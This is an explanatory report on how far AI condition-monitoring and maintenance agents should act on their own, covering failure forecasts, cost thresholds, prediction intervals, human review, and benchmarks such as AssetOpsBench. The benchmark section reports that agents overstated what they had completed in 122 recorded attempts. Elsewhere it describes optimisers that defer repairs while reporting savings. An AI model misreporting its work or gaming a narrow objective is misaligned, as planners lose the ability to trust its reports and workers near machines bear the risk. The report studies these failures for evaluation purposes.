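# Autonomous maintenance decisions: how much authority condition-monitoring AI should have, and who answers for it

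## From sensor reading to maintenance action

Condition monitoring means measuring a machine's state while it is in service to detect developing faults. Factories, power stations, railways and airlines use it on pumps, motors, turbines and gearboxes, because vibration, temperature or oil condition often changes well before these machines fail. Traditionally, the system issued a warning and a person decided what to do. Some software now writes repair orders, reschedules planned work, lowers a machine's load or shuts it down. Any company that runs machinery must therefore decide which of these steps software may take without a person, and who answers for the result.

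How much authority the AI should have, and who answers for it, depends on the step between sensor reading and maintenance action. An ordinary fault shows why, such as a ball bearing in a paper mill's water pump whose outer ring has begun to flake.

### One bearing, from measurement to repair

ISO's *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machines* (2007), an international standard for processing condition-monitoring data, divides the software's work into six blocks: data acquisition, data manipulation, state detection, health assessment, prognostic assessment and advisory generation. The last block produces advice, and ordering the repair, carrying it out and learning from it fall outside the six blocks. ISO also expressly leaves out how an error in one block spreads through the others, although a false reading at the start can lead to a needless repair.

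An accelerometer on the bearing housing turns vibration into a voltage, which the monitoring system stores as a digital recording. An engineer chose the sensor's position and sampling rate long ago. Under ISO's scheme, the software should mark its data as good, bad or undetermined in these early blocks, which matters because a faulty cable can set off the same alarm as a damaged bearing.

Anomaly detection checks the recording against a limit and raises an alarm if the limit is crossed. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in process plants. The plants produce too many recordings for people to check each one, so analysts write a rule for every monitored component, such as a threshold on some feature of the signal. Software then applies the rule,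 and no person decides whether to raise each alarm. These systems miss few faults, but analysts consider fewer than 20% of the alarms informative.

Diagnosis identifies the fault, such as a flaw in one ring of a ball bearing. Each time a ball rolls over the flaw, it makes a small impact. The number of impacts per second depends on the bearing's geometry, the shaft speed and whether the flaw is on the inner or outer ring. Software compares peaks in the vibration spectrum with the rates expected for each ring, and a match points to the damaged one. A human analyst still judges how bad the damage is, and the analysts who worked with Löwenmark and colleagues said better tools would help most with that judgement.

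Once the fault is named, prognosis forecasts the part's remaining useful life, which is the time or number of cycles before it no longer does its job. The forecast draws on the trend in the readings, the expected load and the history of similar bearings, and it should be a range rather than a single date. A graph in NASA's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance Guide for Facilities and Collateral Equipment* (2008) shows that a useful forecast is possible for only a small part of a fault's life. Early on, the data show only that failure is some way off. Later, the remaining life is clearly limited, but the estimate is so imprecise that the advice on the graph is not to tell the operator unless asked. For a period after that, the forecast is good enough to alert the operator and recommend action. Once the time left is shorter than the forecast's margin of error, it is too late to act.

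Human analysts still do most of this forecasting. Löwenmark and colleagues built them an assistant based on a large language model, but acknowledge that it has no robust way to predict how a fault will grow. It interpolates from similar past cases, so the dates it suggests reflect the fault's severity more than remaining life.

Once they have a forecast, the analyst and the maintenance planner choose what to do. Löwenmark and colleagues think that a model with accurate and robust forecasts would come very close to being able to set maintenance policy by itself. But Kai Goebel, who founded NASA's Prognostics Center of Excellence, argues in the Maintworld interview *From Prediction to Decision* that the bottleneck is managing what follows the forecast, which has progressed much less than forecasting itself, where progress has been great. If a machine will probably fail in three weeks, somebody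 still has to decide whether to cut the load, bring the maintenance forward or wait for a part. Goebel's view looks stronger, because Löwenmark and colleagues' own list of what experts use to make a recommendation includes the next planned stop, the effect on production and tacit knowledge, none of which is in the vibration signal.

An analyst or planner turns the choice into a work order, the formal instruction to carry out a maintenance task. A technician then isolates the pump, opens it and changes the bearing. This is often the first time in the process that anyone has looked at the bearing itself.

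The technician's notes inform later maintenance decisions. NASA wants such findings to go back into both design and future maintenance, and Löwenmark and colleagues use old annotations and work orders in place of the fault labels that industrial data lack, so a careless note becomes training data. The record also cannot show how long a bearing would have run if it had not been replaced. Unless someone examines the old part, a needless replacement looks the same as a timely one.

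### When to do the work

NASA accepts run-to-failure, which means waiting for a machine to break down, as a deliberate choice for some equipment. On a critical pump, this approach is expensive. The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) lists overtime, unplanned downtime and damage to neighbouring equipment among the costs.

Scheduled maintenance, also called preventive maintenance, is done at set intervals of calendar time or running hours. PNNL estimates that it saves 12% to 18% on average compared with a purely reactive programme. It suits parts that wear predictably, which bearings often do not. NASA describes a test in which engineers ran thirty identical ball bearings to failure. The bearings' lives varied so widely that no fixed replacement age would have worked.

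In condition-based maintenance, a measurement of the machine's actual state triggers the work. Predictive maintenance adds a forecast of how the machine will degrade, so Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* treats it as a kind of condition-based maintenance. Usage varies, though, and PNNL calls both predictive.

Prescriptive maintenance is the loosest of these terms. It usually means that software also recommends the action, and sometimes that it carries the action out. Much of the current interest is in maintenance agents, which use a large language model to plan steps and operate tools such as databases and work-order systems. *Toward Autonomous LLM-Based AI Agents for Predictive Maintenance* (2025), a review from the Politecnico di Torino, finds near-term value in agents that inform people and support their decisions, and argues that more autonomy needs stronger governance, benchmarks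 and safety evidence.

Any method that relies on measurement depends on the P-F interval, the time from when a developing fault first becomes detectable (point P) to functional failure (point F). A machine has functionally failed when it can no longer perform as required, which can happen before it breaks down. Reliabilityweb, a trade site, gives the example of a pump that has to deliver 100 gallons. When its output has dropped to 105 and is still falling, the pump has reached point P, a potential failure. Below 100, it has functionally failed, although it is still running.

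A common rule is to inspect at half the P-F interval. Gary West, a reactor-plant maintenance specialist who also writes for Reliabilityweb, argues that this is too seldom where a missed fault could injure someone, and he uses a formula from the US Naval Air Systems Command instead. Let θ be the chance that one inspection catches a fault that is there, and P the acceptable chance of missing it altogether. The number of inspections that must fit into the interval is then

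n = ln(P) / ln(1 − θ)

Suppose the pump bearing gives 12 weeks' warning, one check catches 90% of faults and the mill will accept one miss in a thousand. Then n = ln(0.001) / ln(0.1) = 3, so the mill should check every four weeks. The half-interval rule would give six weeks. If a miss could kill someone and the mill will accept only one in 100,000, n rises to 5 and the interval falls to about 17 days.

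The formula treats every check as an independent chance to catch the fault. A sensor with a broken cable misses every time, so taking more readings from it doesn't make detection more likely. Only the part of the interval left after detection is available for the repair. If the check in week four misses the fault and the check in week eight finds it, four weeks remain to get a bearing and a crew. Once a reading crosses the alert limit, NASA shortens the time between checks to between a third and a quarter of what it was.

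### Monitoring, control and protection

The pump in the mill has three systems attached to it. The control system keeps water flowing at the rate the mill needs by changing the motor speed or moving a valve. The monitoring system measures the machine's health and does not need to move anything. The protective system trips the pump, or shuts it down automatically, when vibration, temperature or pressure crosses a set limit. Where a failure could cause serious harm, a safety instrumented system does this last job, using a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators to bring the process to a safe state.

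*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with eight partner agencies, divides a plant's systems into levels. Sensors and actuators are at the bottom, followed by local controllers, operators' supervisory systems, site-wide data stores, and the business network at the top. Predictive maintenance models typically work on the site-wide data, and language models on the business network. In CISA's example, the maintenance model has read-only access to plant data, so it can recommend downtime but cannot move a valve. This separation is not complete everywhere, because some modern controllers run small pre-trained models to detect anomalies or balance load.

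Read-only access to the pump is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. Work orders are usually kept in a business system, and software that can write to that system can postpone the bearing job without sending the pump a command.

### Adding work, deferring it, derating and stopping

Once the forecast is in, a system with authority to act could do one of four things about the bearing.

| Action | How fast it takes effect | Way back | Who bears an error |
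|---|---|---|---|
| Adding work | Days or weeks, when the crew arrives | Cancel the job before the crew opens the pump | The maintenance budget and the crew |
| Deferring work: postponing or cancelling a task that was due | At once in the schedule; any damage comes later | Reinstate the job, if the fault leaves time | People near the pump when it fails, and those who rely on it |
| Derating: running at reduced load or speed | Seconds to minutes | Restore the load; the lost output stays lost | Production, and other machines that take up the load |
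| Stopping | Seconds | Restart, which can take minutes or days | Production, and anyone who needs the flow |

Extra maintenance is often the cautious choice for a single bearing, but it can also cause failures. PNNL warns that technicians can damage components during unnecessary maintenance, and NASA found that scheduled overhauls in many cases raise the overall failure rate, because freshly overhauled equipment has early failures of its own. An agent that ordered an inspection at every faint signal would waste the crew's time and damage some of the machines.

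Deferring maintenance is the action to worry about most, because a wrong deferral is hard to notice. No alarm sounds, and the pump runs for weeks as it would have if the decision had been right. A planner could reverse the decision at any point in those weeks but has no particular reason to check it. By contrast, everyone in the control room notices a wrongful stop within seconds.

Goebel counts load reduction among the forms of autonomy open to highly automated plants. It gives the plant more time but reduces output, and an operator who disagrees can turn the load back up. Stopping the machine protects the bearing better, but it is not always the safe choice. If the pump supplies cooling water to a hot process, shutting it down to save a bearing may do far more damage than a bearing failure could. NASA makes the same point with two identical exhaust fans, one serving a restroom and the other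 a smoke-extraction system. They need different maintenance because the consequences of failure differ, even if their vibration readings are the same.

### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action, while with a human on the loop, it acts by itself under the supervision of a person who can intervene. The mill already mixes arrangements. A work order needs someone's approval, but the trip is automatic because no one could approve it in time. The analysts who write alarm rules have a role closer to what *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, calls human in command, where people set the limits in advance and the software works within them.

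Nearly everyone interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move towards a human on the loop. One interviewee, who supported keeping people in the loop in the energy industry, said companies could at some point "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grows.

An approval button does not guarantee that anyone is checking. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which follows a taxonomy by Baum and Laux, treats a person who must approve every output as a gate in the process. On this account, the gate provides no oversight if approval becomes routine, and real oversight comes from someone outside the normal chain who can stop or change what it produces. This is persuasive for a slow action such as a deferral, where a supervisor has weeks to step in if something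 alerts them to it. It offers little protection against a mistaken trip, which is over before the supervisor has read the screen.

CISA holds that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. That rules out blaming the software, but it doesn't settle who is responsible. If the bearing seizes after an automated deferral of maintenance, the candidates include the analyst who wrote the alarm rule years earlier, the planner who clicked "approve", the supplier that trained the model, and the company that runs the mill.

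## How a failure forecast becomes a decision

Suppose the monitoring software at the paper mill forecasts that the pump bearing may fail before the next planned stop, four weeks away. The mill can shut the pump down now and change the bearing, or keep it running and change the bearing during the planned stop. The right choice depends on both the forecast and what each outcome would cost.

### The cost threshold

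Stopping the pump now would cost 60,000 dollars, mostly in lost production. The same job would cost 20,000 dollars in the planned window, when the mill is down anyway. If the bearing fails before then, damage and unplanned downtime would bring the cost to 400,000 dollars. These costs are C_now, C_plan and C_fail, and p is the probability of failure before the window.

Stopping costs C_now whether or not the bearing would have lasted. Waiting costs C_fail with probability p and C_plan otherwise, so its expected cost is

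p × C_fail + (1 − p) × C_plan

The mill should stop now if C_now is lower than that, which rearranges to

p > (C_now − C_plan) / (C_fail − C_plan)

The numerator is the extra cost of acting early, and the denominator is the extra cost of a failure. With the mill's figures, the threshold is 40,000 / 380,000, or about 10.5%. The expected cost of waiting is 39,000 dollars if p is 5%, so waiting is the better choice, but it rises to 77,000 dollars if p is 15%, so the mill should stop.

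With a threshold this low, most stops will look unnecessary afterwards. Of the bearings the mill replaces at a failure probability of 11%, about nine in ten would have lasted until the maintenance window. A manager who counts these replacements as mistakes and tells the planner to wait for more certainty will raise the mill's costs.

Koutas and Straub (2025), in *Leaf It to Renewal*, derive a rule of the same form for a part that a company can replace only at regular opportunities. They calculate the cost of acting early as the long-run maintenance cost per day multiplied by the days until the next opportunity, because giving up a day of service life brings the next replacement a day closer. A common shortcut divides the cost of a preventive replacement by the cost of a failure. It gives a threshold of 5% or 15%, depending on which repair cost the mill enters, and neither is right here. In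 Koutas and Straub's simulations, the shortcut led to higher costs than their rule.

Like the mill's rule, Koutas and Straub's compares acting now with acting at one later date. They acknowledge that this comparison tends to trigger maintenance too early, because a company that waits gets new readings and can decide again. If the planner can still stop the pump next week, the formula somewhat undervalues waiting.

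### When the probability is wrong

A forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match how often failures occur, so about 5% of the bearings with a 5% forecast should fail. Suppose the true failure rate for those bearings is 15%. The planner waits because the expected cost of waiting appears to be 39,000 dollars, compared with 60,000 for stopping. The true expected cost of waiting is 77,000 dollars, so each of these decisions loses 17,000 dollars on average. If the forecast is 15% and the true rate is 5%, the mill pays 60,000 dollars to stop when waiting would have cost 39,000 on average, a loss of 21,000.

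A forecast error matters to this decision only if it moves p across the threshold. If the forecast is 1% and the true probability is 9%, the forecast is badly wrong, but waiting is still the right choice. So it makes sense to judge forecasting software by the maintenance costs it leads to, as Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues (2023) do in *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance*. They apply the forecasts and a decision rule to machines that ran to failure, divide the total cost by the total running time, and compare the result with what perfect foresight would have achieved.

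The mill may not notice the miscalibration for a long time. If it lets 20 bearings run, each with a forecast failure risk of 5%, it should expect one failure. If the true risk is 15%, it should expect three, but there is still an 18% chance that it will see one or none.

### Why remaining-life forecasts are uncertain

Serious failures are rare in a well-run plant, so the software has few examples to learn from. *Toward Autonomous LLM-Based AI Agents for Predictive Maintenance* lists limited and unbalanced training data among the field's main problems, along with models that transfer poorly between machines, sites and operating conditions.

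Repairs worsen the shortage of failure data, since a bearing replaced before it fails leaves no failure date. Survival models can learn from these incomplete records, which statisticians call censored, but they can't recover the missing dates. *Rashomon perspective for measuring uncertainty in the survival predictive maintenance models* (2025) compared 19 of these models on NASA's simulated turbofan engines. Uncertainty grew at later times, when fewer engines remained under observation, and relying on a single model was riskier for some groups of engines.

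More data can remove only some of the uncertainty in a failure forecast, because a bearing's remaining life depends on the load it will carry next month, which nobody knows yet. If a paper mill switches to a heavier grade of paper, last year's wear rates may no longer apply.

Sensors also fail and age, and slow drift is harder to spot than a broken cable. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) trained models on readings from a low-cost air-quality sensor on an Italian city road up to the end of November, then used them through the winter. Each model gave a range that should have contained the true pollution level 95% of the time. On readings from the training months that were kept out of training, the ranges did so 93% to 97% of the time. From December to March, one method's monthly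 figure was 69% to 74% and another's was 86% to 93%, a drop that the tests on earlier months had not revealed.

### Prediction intervals

A forecast can show its uncertainty as a prediction interval, such as "18 to 42 days" instead of "30 days". According to *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation* (2022), intervals should be short, widen for harder cases, and contain the true value with a stated probability. The share of intervals that contain the true value is called coverage.

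Conformal prediction gets the coverage right without assuming a particular shape for the errors. An engineer keeps, say, 99 bearings with known lives out of the training data. The model forecasts each bearing's life, and the engineer sorts the errors by size. For a 95% interval, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If that is 12 days, a forecast of 30 days becomes an interval of 18 to 42 days. The method guarantees average coverage of at least 95% if the next bearing is exchangeable with the 99, meaning that it could have been any one of them.

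Conformal intervals work well when the test cases resemble the training data. Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, and under this condition the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of cases on every dataset. Methods without the conformal guarantee can also come close to this coverage. Sharma (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines*, trained a neural network to estimate its own error and reports coverage of 93.5% to 95.2% on the NASA engines.

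The results were much worse when Lawal and colleagues used test cases unlike the training data, such as ship speeds or air temperatures higher than any in the records. For the 11 methods that always give an interval, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75%. Coverage stayed higher on the engine and air-sensor data, at 81% on average. In the engine test, the training engines had only compressor faults, while the test engines could also have fan faults.

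Prediction intervals can have high coverage and still be too wide for planners to use. On data from a naval gas turbine, one method's intervals covered every case but were twice as wide as the whole range of values in the data.

Calibration is easy to get wrong even when conditions don't change. Lawal and colleagues compared setting aside whole engines for calibration with setting aside random readings from all the engines. With random readings, one conformal method's coverage of new engines fell from 96% to 90%, and from 90% to 78% in the worst-covered band of remaining life. The model had already trained on other readings from the same engines, so its errors on the readings set aside looked too small. Similarly, a thousand readings from the mill's pump are evidence about only that pump.

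Intervals can also hide a cost decision. *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026) suggests removing a compressor when the lower end of the interval crosses a safety threshold, even if the central forecast has not. This is sensible for aircraft, but if a 95% interval misses equally often at each end, only 2.5% of failures come before the lower end. Replacing the pump bearing as soon as that end reaches the planned window means stopping at a failure probability of 2.5%, which makes financial sense only if a failure costs about 1.6 million dollars.

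### Referring uncertain cases to a person

Software can also decide only the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to a person. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes the classic version, Chow's rule, under which a classifier gives an answer only when its confidence reaches a set threshold. A higher threshold leaves fewer errors among the answers but sends more cases to people.

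A review of the pump is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. Suppose p is 10%, but this is an average of two equally likely possibilities, a minor flaw with a 5% chance of failure and a spreading crack with a 15% chance. Without further information, the mill should wait, at an expected cost of 58,000 dollars. If an analyst can tell the two apart, the mill waits if the flaw is minor and stops if the crack is spreading. The expected cost then falls to 49,500 dollars, so the review is worth up to 8,500 dollars. If the possibilities had been 1% and 5%, the mill would have waited either way and the review would have been worth nothing.

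*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested referral to a technician on 76,000 records from Scania trucks, of which 1.7% involved a failure in the air pressure system. For each record, the software lists the labels that fit the data, which can be "healthy", "faulty", both or neither. If exactly one label fits, the software acts on it. Otherwise, a technician reviews the record.

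Ordinary conformal calibration, set to include the correct label 90% of the time overall, did so for only 0.8% of failures. Healthy trucks are so common that the software can reach 90% on them alone. Calibrating the two classes separately raised the figure for failures to 89.8%, but sent 34.1% of cases to technicians. At that rate, technicians would review 341 of every 1,000 records, though only about 17 of those 1,000 involve a failure.

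Singh and colleagues also report that referral cut expected breakdown costs by 65.3% compared with a tuned threshold. That figure is less trustworthy than the coverage results because it depends on the assumption that a missed failure costs ten times as much as a false alarm. The paper's summary table also gives an average cost of 0.021 with 71.9% of cases referred, which is possible only if reviews are almost free. The break-even formula is still useful. The most a review can cost is the average saving from fewer errors divided by the share of cases referred. Reviewer mistakes reduce that saving, and with the paper's standard settings it disappeared once reviewers were wrong in about 18% of cases.

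Referral also depends on the software detecting that a case is unfamiliar. One method tested by Lawal and colleagues can withhold its interval, and it did so in 37% of cases on the engines with the unseen fault. In the remaining cases, 97% of its intervals contained the true value. However, the method checks whether new readings resemble the training readings, and a new fault can produce familiar readings from a machine with a much shorter life. The 97% was a good result on this dataset, but it is not guaranteed. When the same method forecast the strength of concrete older than any in its training data, it gave intervals for only 3% of cases, and just 67% of those contained the true value.

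When a person takes over the decision, they need more than a percentage. *Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning* (2025) covers the motors that move railway switches. The system's display shows maintenance staff the type of anomaly, a confidence level and the raw signal, so they can check the diagnosis themselves.

### Scheduling many machines

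A mill has many machines and a limited number of technicians, so it can't decide about each bearing separately. The production plan alone can change the pump's threshold substantially, as these illustrative dollar figures show.

| Situation | Stop now | Planned repair | Failure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 60,000 | 20,000 | 400,000 | 10.5% |
| Line already down for another job | 25,000 | 20,000 | 400,000 | 1.3% |
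| Rush order, so downtime costs more | 120,000 | 20,000 | 500,000 | 20.8% |
| Standby pump limits the loss | 60,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 50% |

When only one crew is free, the machine most likely to fail isn't always the one to service first. Stopping a pump with a 12% chance of failure saves 5,600 dollars on average under normal running, while stopping one that has a 30% chance of failure but also has a standby loses 16,000 dollars.

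The calculation also changes when machines depend on each other. *Branching out* (2026) studies series systems, in which one failed component stops the whole system. A simple benchmark policy in the paper gives each component its own threshold, equal to the fixed cost of a stop plus the component's own cost, all divided by the cost of failure. This assumes every job needs a separate stop, but if the crew can change two bearings in one stop, the mill pays the fixed cost only once.

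The mill has to order spare parts well before the repair. If a bearing takes six weeks to arrive, the mill must estimate how likely a failure is within six weeks, and weigh the cost of keeping a spare against the cost of having the pump out of service without one. In simulations by Koutas and Straub, the choice of rule made a much larger difference to ordering than to replacement.

The number of possible schedules grows quickly with the number of machines. With 20 machines and a choice of acting or waiting on each, a single week has over a million possible schedules. Optimisation software searches them for the cheapest one that stays within the limits on crews, parts and production. With reinforcement learning, the software tries decisions, usually in a simulated plant, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total.

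Koutas and Straub say that deep reinforcement learning often achieves the best results, but it needs either a lot of failure data or an accurate model of how the equipment wears, and companies usually have neither. Engineers also struggle to see the reason for a particular action. Simple rules are easier to check, but they can also go wrong with little data. When Koutas and Straub tuned a single threshold on only 10 failure histories, the results were sometimes much worse than with the default threshold.

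### How a bad objective rewards deferral

Optimisation software minimises only the costs that an engineer includes in its objective. Suppose the pump has a 15% chance of failing before the window, so the mill should stop it, but the objective covers only this quarter's spending and the quarter ends in two weeks. If a third of the risk falls within those two weeks, the software calculates the cost of waiting as 5% of 400,000 dollars, or 20,000 dollars, and the cost of stopping as 60,000 dollars. It defers the job and reports a saving, although the full expected cost of waiting is 77,000 dollars.

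Leaving out other people's losses has a similar effect. If a customer bears 250,000 of the 400,000 dollars and the objective counts only the mill's own costs, the threshold rises from 10.5% to 31%.

Software that can move the planned stop may keep postponing it. Say the bearing has a 4% chance of failing in any given week, and each week the software compares an immediate stop with a planned repair one week later. The 4% is always below the threshold, so the software waits each time. After 12 weeks, the chance that the bearing has failed is 39%. The planner can prevent repeated postponement by counting the risk from the date the job was first due and limiting how often the software may defer it.

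A better objective is the long-run cost per hour of operation, including the cost of failures. Kamariotis and colleagues use this cost in their metric. Over a long enough period, the total includes the cost of bad deferrals. This doesn't help if the simulator used for training rarely produces failures, because deferring maintenance is then rewarded almost every time.

### When someone could be hurt

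Suppose a pump failure would have a 1 in 200 chance of killing someone nearby. If the company prices that risk by valuing a prevented death at 10 million dollars, the risk adds 50,000 dollars to the cost of a failure, and the threshold falls only from 10.5% to 9.3%. Just below this threshold, the mill would keep the pump running with about a 1 in 2,150 chance of killing someone, to save 40,000 dollars on the repair.

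The alternative is a fixed limit that no saving can override. If the company allows no deferral with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a death, it must stop the pump once the probability of failure passes 0.2%.

Supporters of pricing can point out that this limit implies a value of about 3.9 billion dollars per death prevented. The mill could probably save more lives by spending some of that money on machine guards or fire protection. Repairs are also dangerous, so a limit based only on the pump's risk could expose technicians to more danger than the repair prevents. Stating a price at least lets people examine a trade-off that would otherwise stay hidden.

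But when the risk of death is given a price, the acceptable danger changes with the market. With the rush order in the table, and the same 50,000 dollars added for the risk of death, the threshold rises to 18.9%. The tolerated chance of a death roughly doubles, to 1 in 1,060, because the mill has more paper to sell. The company keeps the extra profit from a risk that falls on the workers near the pump. Pricing also depends on small probabilities of failure and injury, for which there is the least data.

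The stronger case is for setting a fixed limit on the risk of serious injury and using the cost rule to choose among the options that meet it. In an optimiser, the limit should be a constraint, because a large enough saving can always outweigh a penalty in the cost function. Applying a limit of 0.2% still requires a reliable forecast, and the coverage results give little reason to expect one in unfamiliar conditions. Where the forecast isn't good enough, the company needs a limit on something it can measure directly, such as vibration or temperature.

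None of this software can determine what a failure costs or how much danger is acceptable. Koutas and Straub take the costs as given, and Singh and colleagues chose theirs for the experiment. In a real plant, maintenance planners know the repair costs, and production and finance staff can estimate the losses from downtime. Safety engineers should propose the injury limits, and the people who work near the machine should have a say. Senior management at the operating company should approve both the costs and the injury limits, within the law. If nobody sets these values, how long the mill's pump keeps running will depend on the supplier's default settings, chosen by a software engineer who has never seen the pump.

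## What AI maintenance systems do today, and how often they are wrong

Before the mill can apply its cost rule to the pump, someone has to find the pump's records, work out what the vibration means and write up the job. Maintenance agents now do part of this work. Most published systems stop at a recommendation or a draft work order, and a person decides what to do with it. It is much less clear how often the recommendations are wrong, because most tests are based on written questions, not on what a technician found inside the machine.

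### From an alert to a draft work order

Suppose the pump's vibration alarm goes off. The agent receives the alert and a prompt that describes its task and lists its tools, which are functions the language model can call, such as a database search. The model writes down what to do next, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats the cycle until it has an answer. For the pump, the steps might look like this.

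| Step | What the agent does | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Data retrieval | Fetches the vibration history and past work orders | Read |
| Analysis | Calls a forecasting function, or writes a short program and runs it | Read, plus the right to run code |
| Failure-mode lookup | Compares the symptoms with a list of the ways each part can fail and the sensors that would show it | Read |
| Draft | Fills in the equipment number, suspected fault, priority and proposed job | Write, to a draft |
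| Release | Enters the order in the live maintenance schedule | Write, to live records |
| Memory | Saves notes for later cases | Write, to its own knowledge base |

Releasing the order turns advice into action. A plant can let an agent that drafts orders release them too by changing one permission, but this change does not make the agent more accurate.

An agent that writes code may also have write access that is easy to overlook, because its code runs with whatever rights the plant gives the program that executes it. Telling the agent in a prompt to only read data is therefore weaker protection than giving it a read-only database account.

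The assistant that Löwenmark and colleagues built can update a knowledge base that it consults again later, so a wrong tip from a user could affect many later diagnoses before anyone noticed. In one test, a user told it to add a new method for detecting sensor and cable faults and then to look for such faults. It used the new method and ignored another relevant one already in the knowledge base.

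### AssetOpsBench

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a public test that IBM researchers built for agents of this kind. Its 141 tasks use data from four chillers and two air-handling units, the machines that cool a data centre. The data include 2.3 million sensor readings, 53 entries on how parts fail and about 4,200 work orders from 11 years. The researchers spent 18 months developing the tasks with reliability engineers and worded them as an operator would.

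Four specialised agents share the work:

- The IoT agent fetches sensor data.
- The FMSR agent links failure modes to the sensors that can reveal them.
- The TSFM agent uses a pretrained model to forecast readings and detect anomalies.
- The WO agent analyses work orders by writing and running code.

A coordinating model either calls these agents one at a time, choosing each step after seeing the last result, or makes a full plan first, then carries it out. Of the 141 tasks, 99 need one specialised agent and 42 need several.

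In one task, an agent is asked to predict Chiller 9's energy use in a particular week. The chiller was switched off, so its power readings are all zero. The correct response is that there is not enough data for a forecast, so an agent that gives a plausible number fails.

Another language model, Llama 4 Maverick, marks each attempt against a written description of a good answer. It gives separate scores for completing the task, retrieving the right data and verifying the result. Patel and colleagues chose it because its marks were closer to those of human experts than gpt-4.1's marks, which matched the experts' only 69% of the time. However, Llama 4 Maverick was also one of the seven models tested, so some of the attempts it marked were its own.

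OpenAI's gpt-4.1 did best, completing 65% of tasks when it worked step by step. It completed only 38% when it had to plan everything first, and no model completed more than 46% that way. IBM's small Granite model completed 15 of 20 sensor-data tasks but only 2 of 36 work-order tasks. Plant managers who saw only the sensor results could easily trust it with work orders too soon.

Patel and colleagues also looked for patterns in 881 recorded attempts. In about 10%, an agent should have asked for clarification but didn't. When they let the specialised agents ask the coordinator questions, Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate rose from 59% to 66%. They also counted 160 cases in which the agent recovered poorly from an error and 122 in which it overstated what it had completed. Overstatement is particularly harmful in maintenance, because a planner who reads that a job is done has little reason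 to check.

All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so a current agent would probably score higher than 65% on the same tasks.

### Better data or a better score?

A later study, *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026), used 139 of the tasks and moved the records into a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph is a database of items, such as machines, sensors and failure modes, with labelled links between them. To count a chiller's events in 2019, an agent working from documents has to open the files, read the dates and add up the events. With the graph, the language model writes a query and the database counts the events.

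The results look like a large improvement, but the scores come from different marking schemes.

| System | Data | Marking | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1, step by step (Patel and colleagues) | Documents | IBM's criteria, Llama 4 Maverick as judge | 65% |
| gpt-4.1 writing queries (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru) | Graph | Separate pass mark | 83% |
| The same answers | Graph | IBM's criteria, GPT-4o as judge | 71% |
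| Hand-written rules, no language model (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru) | Graph | Separate pass mark | 99% |

Under IBM's criteria, the gain shrinks from 18 percentage points to about 6, and even that comparison involves two different judges. The score for retrieving the right data fell from 77% to 51%. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru attribute this to forecasting tasks, which a database query can't answer because they require running a model.

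They also revised their prompt over three versions, which raised the pass rate on these tasks from 55% to 83%. Some of that gain may not carry over to new questions. The 99% is even less informative about agents, because programmers wrote rules for the types of question in the benchmark. For 53 of the 139 tasks, these rules produced an answer without using the graph.

It is still plausible that the graph helps, because language models make mistakes when they count and cross-reference records, and databases do both reliably. But the study reports a single run using the researchers' own database software, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

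The same system can also write to its database. If the graph has no information on a type of machine, a language model adds the likely failure modes and labels them as model-generated. On 88 tasks covering ten missing types of equipment, a language-model judge passed 82% of the answers. The weaker answers were mostly missing failure modes. The label shows engineers that a model wrote the entries, but not which failure modes are missing. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru leave checking the entries against an authority, such as an ISO standard, to future work.

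### Systems in use

IBM has deployed an agent called CodeReAct in a data centre. Users make requests in ordinary language, and the agent writes and runs Python code to answer them. Its developers first converted the data centre's work orders, alerts and failure codes into standard formats and gave the agent functions for retrieving, counting and forecasting them. A second language model reviews each attempt. If the task isn't finished, the system adds the review to the prompt and tries again.

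*An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (Zhou and Patel, 2026) tested CodeReAct on 36 requests about chillers. Without repeated attempts, it completed 72% of them with a small Granite model and 56% with Mistral Large. Many of the failures were programming errors, such as faulty syntax or undefined variables, which an engineer would notice because no usable answer came back. In a separate comparison, Granite completed 24 requests in one round and 29 when allowed up to five.

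CodeReAct also has a statistical function that forecasts the type of work order a machine will need next, based on which types followed one another in the previous two years. The forecast was right 29% of the time for Chiller 9 and 65% for Chiller 13. Guessing each chiller's most common type every time would have done about as well, since refrigerant management made up 30% of Chiller 9's work orders and routine maintenance made up 68% of Chiller 13's.

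The company makes more favourable claims for the deployed version. *Deployed AI Agents for Industrial Asset Management* (Zhou, Patel and Bhattacharyya, 2026) states that CodeReAct is now part of Maximo, IBM's maintenance-management software, and covers pumps, compressors and cooling towers as well as chillers. Site engineers reported 25% to 40% faster diagnostics and fewer unplanned stops.

A faster diagnosis isn't necessarily more accurate, and unplanned stops can become rarer for other reasons. In 2017, for example, Chiller 9's corrective repairs clustered in summer, so a mild summer might reduce them even without software.

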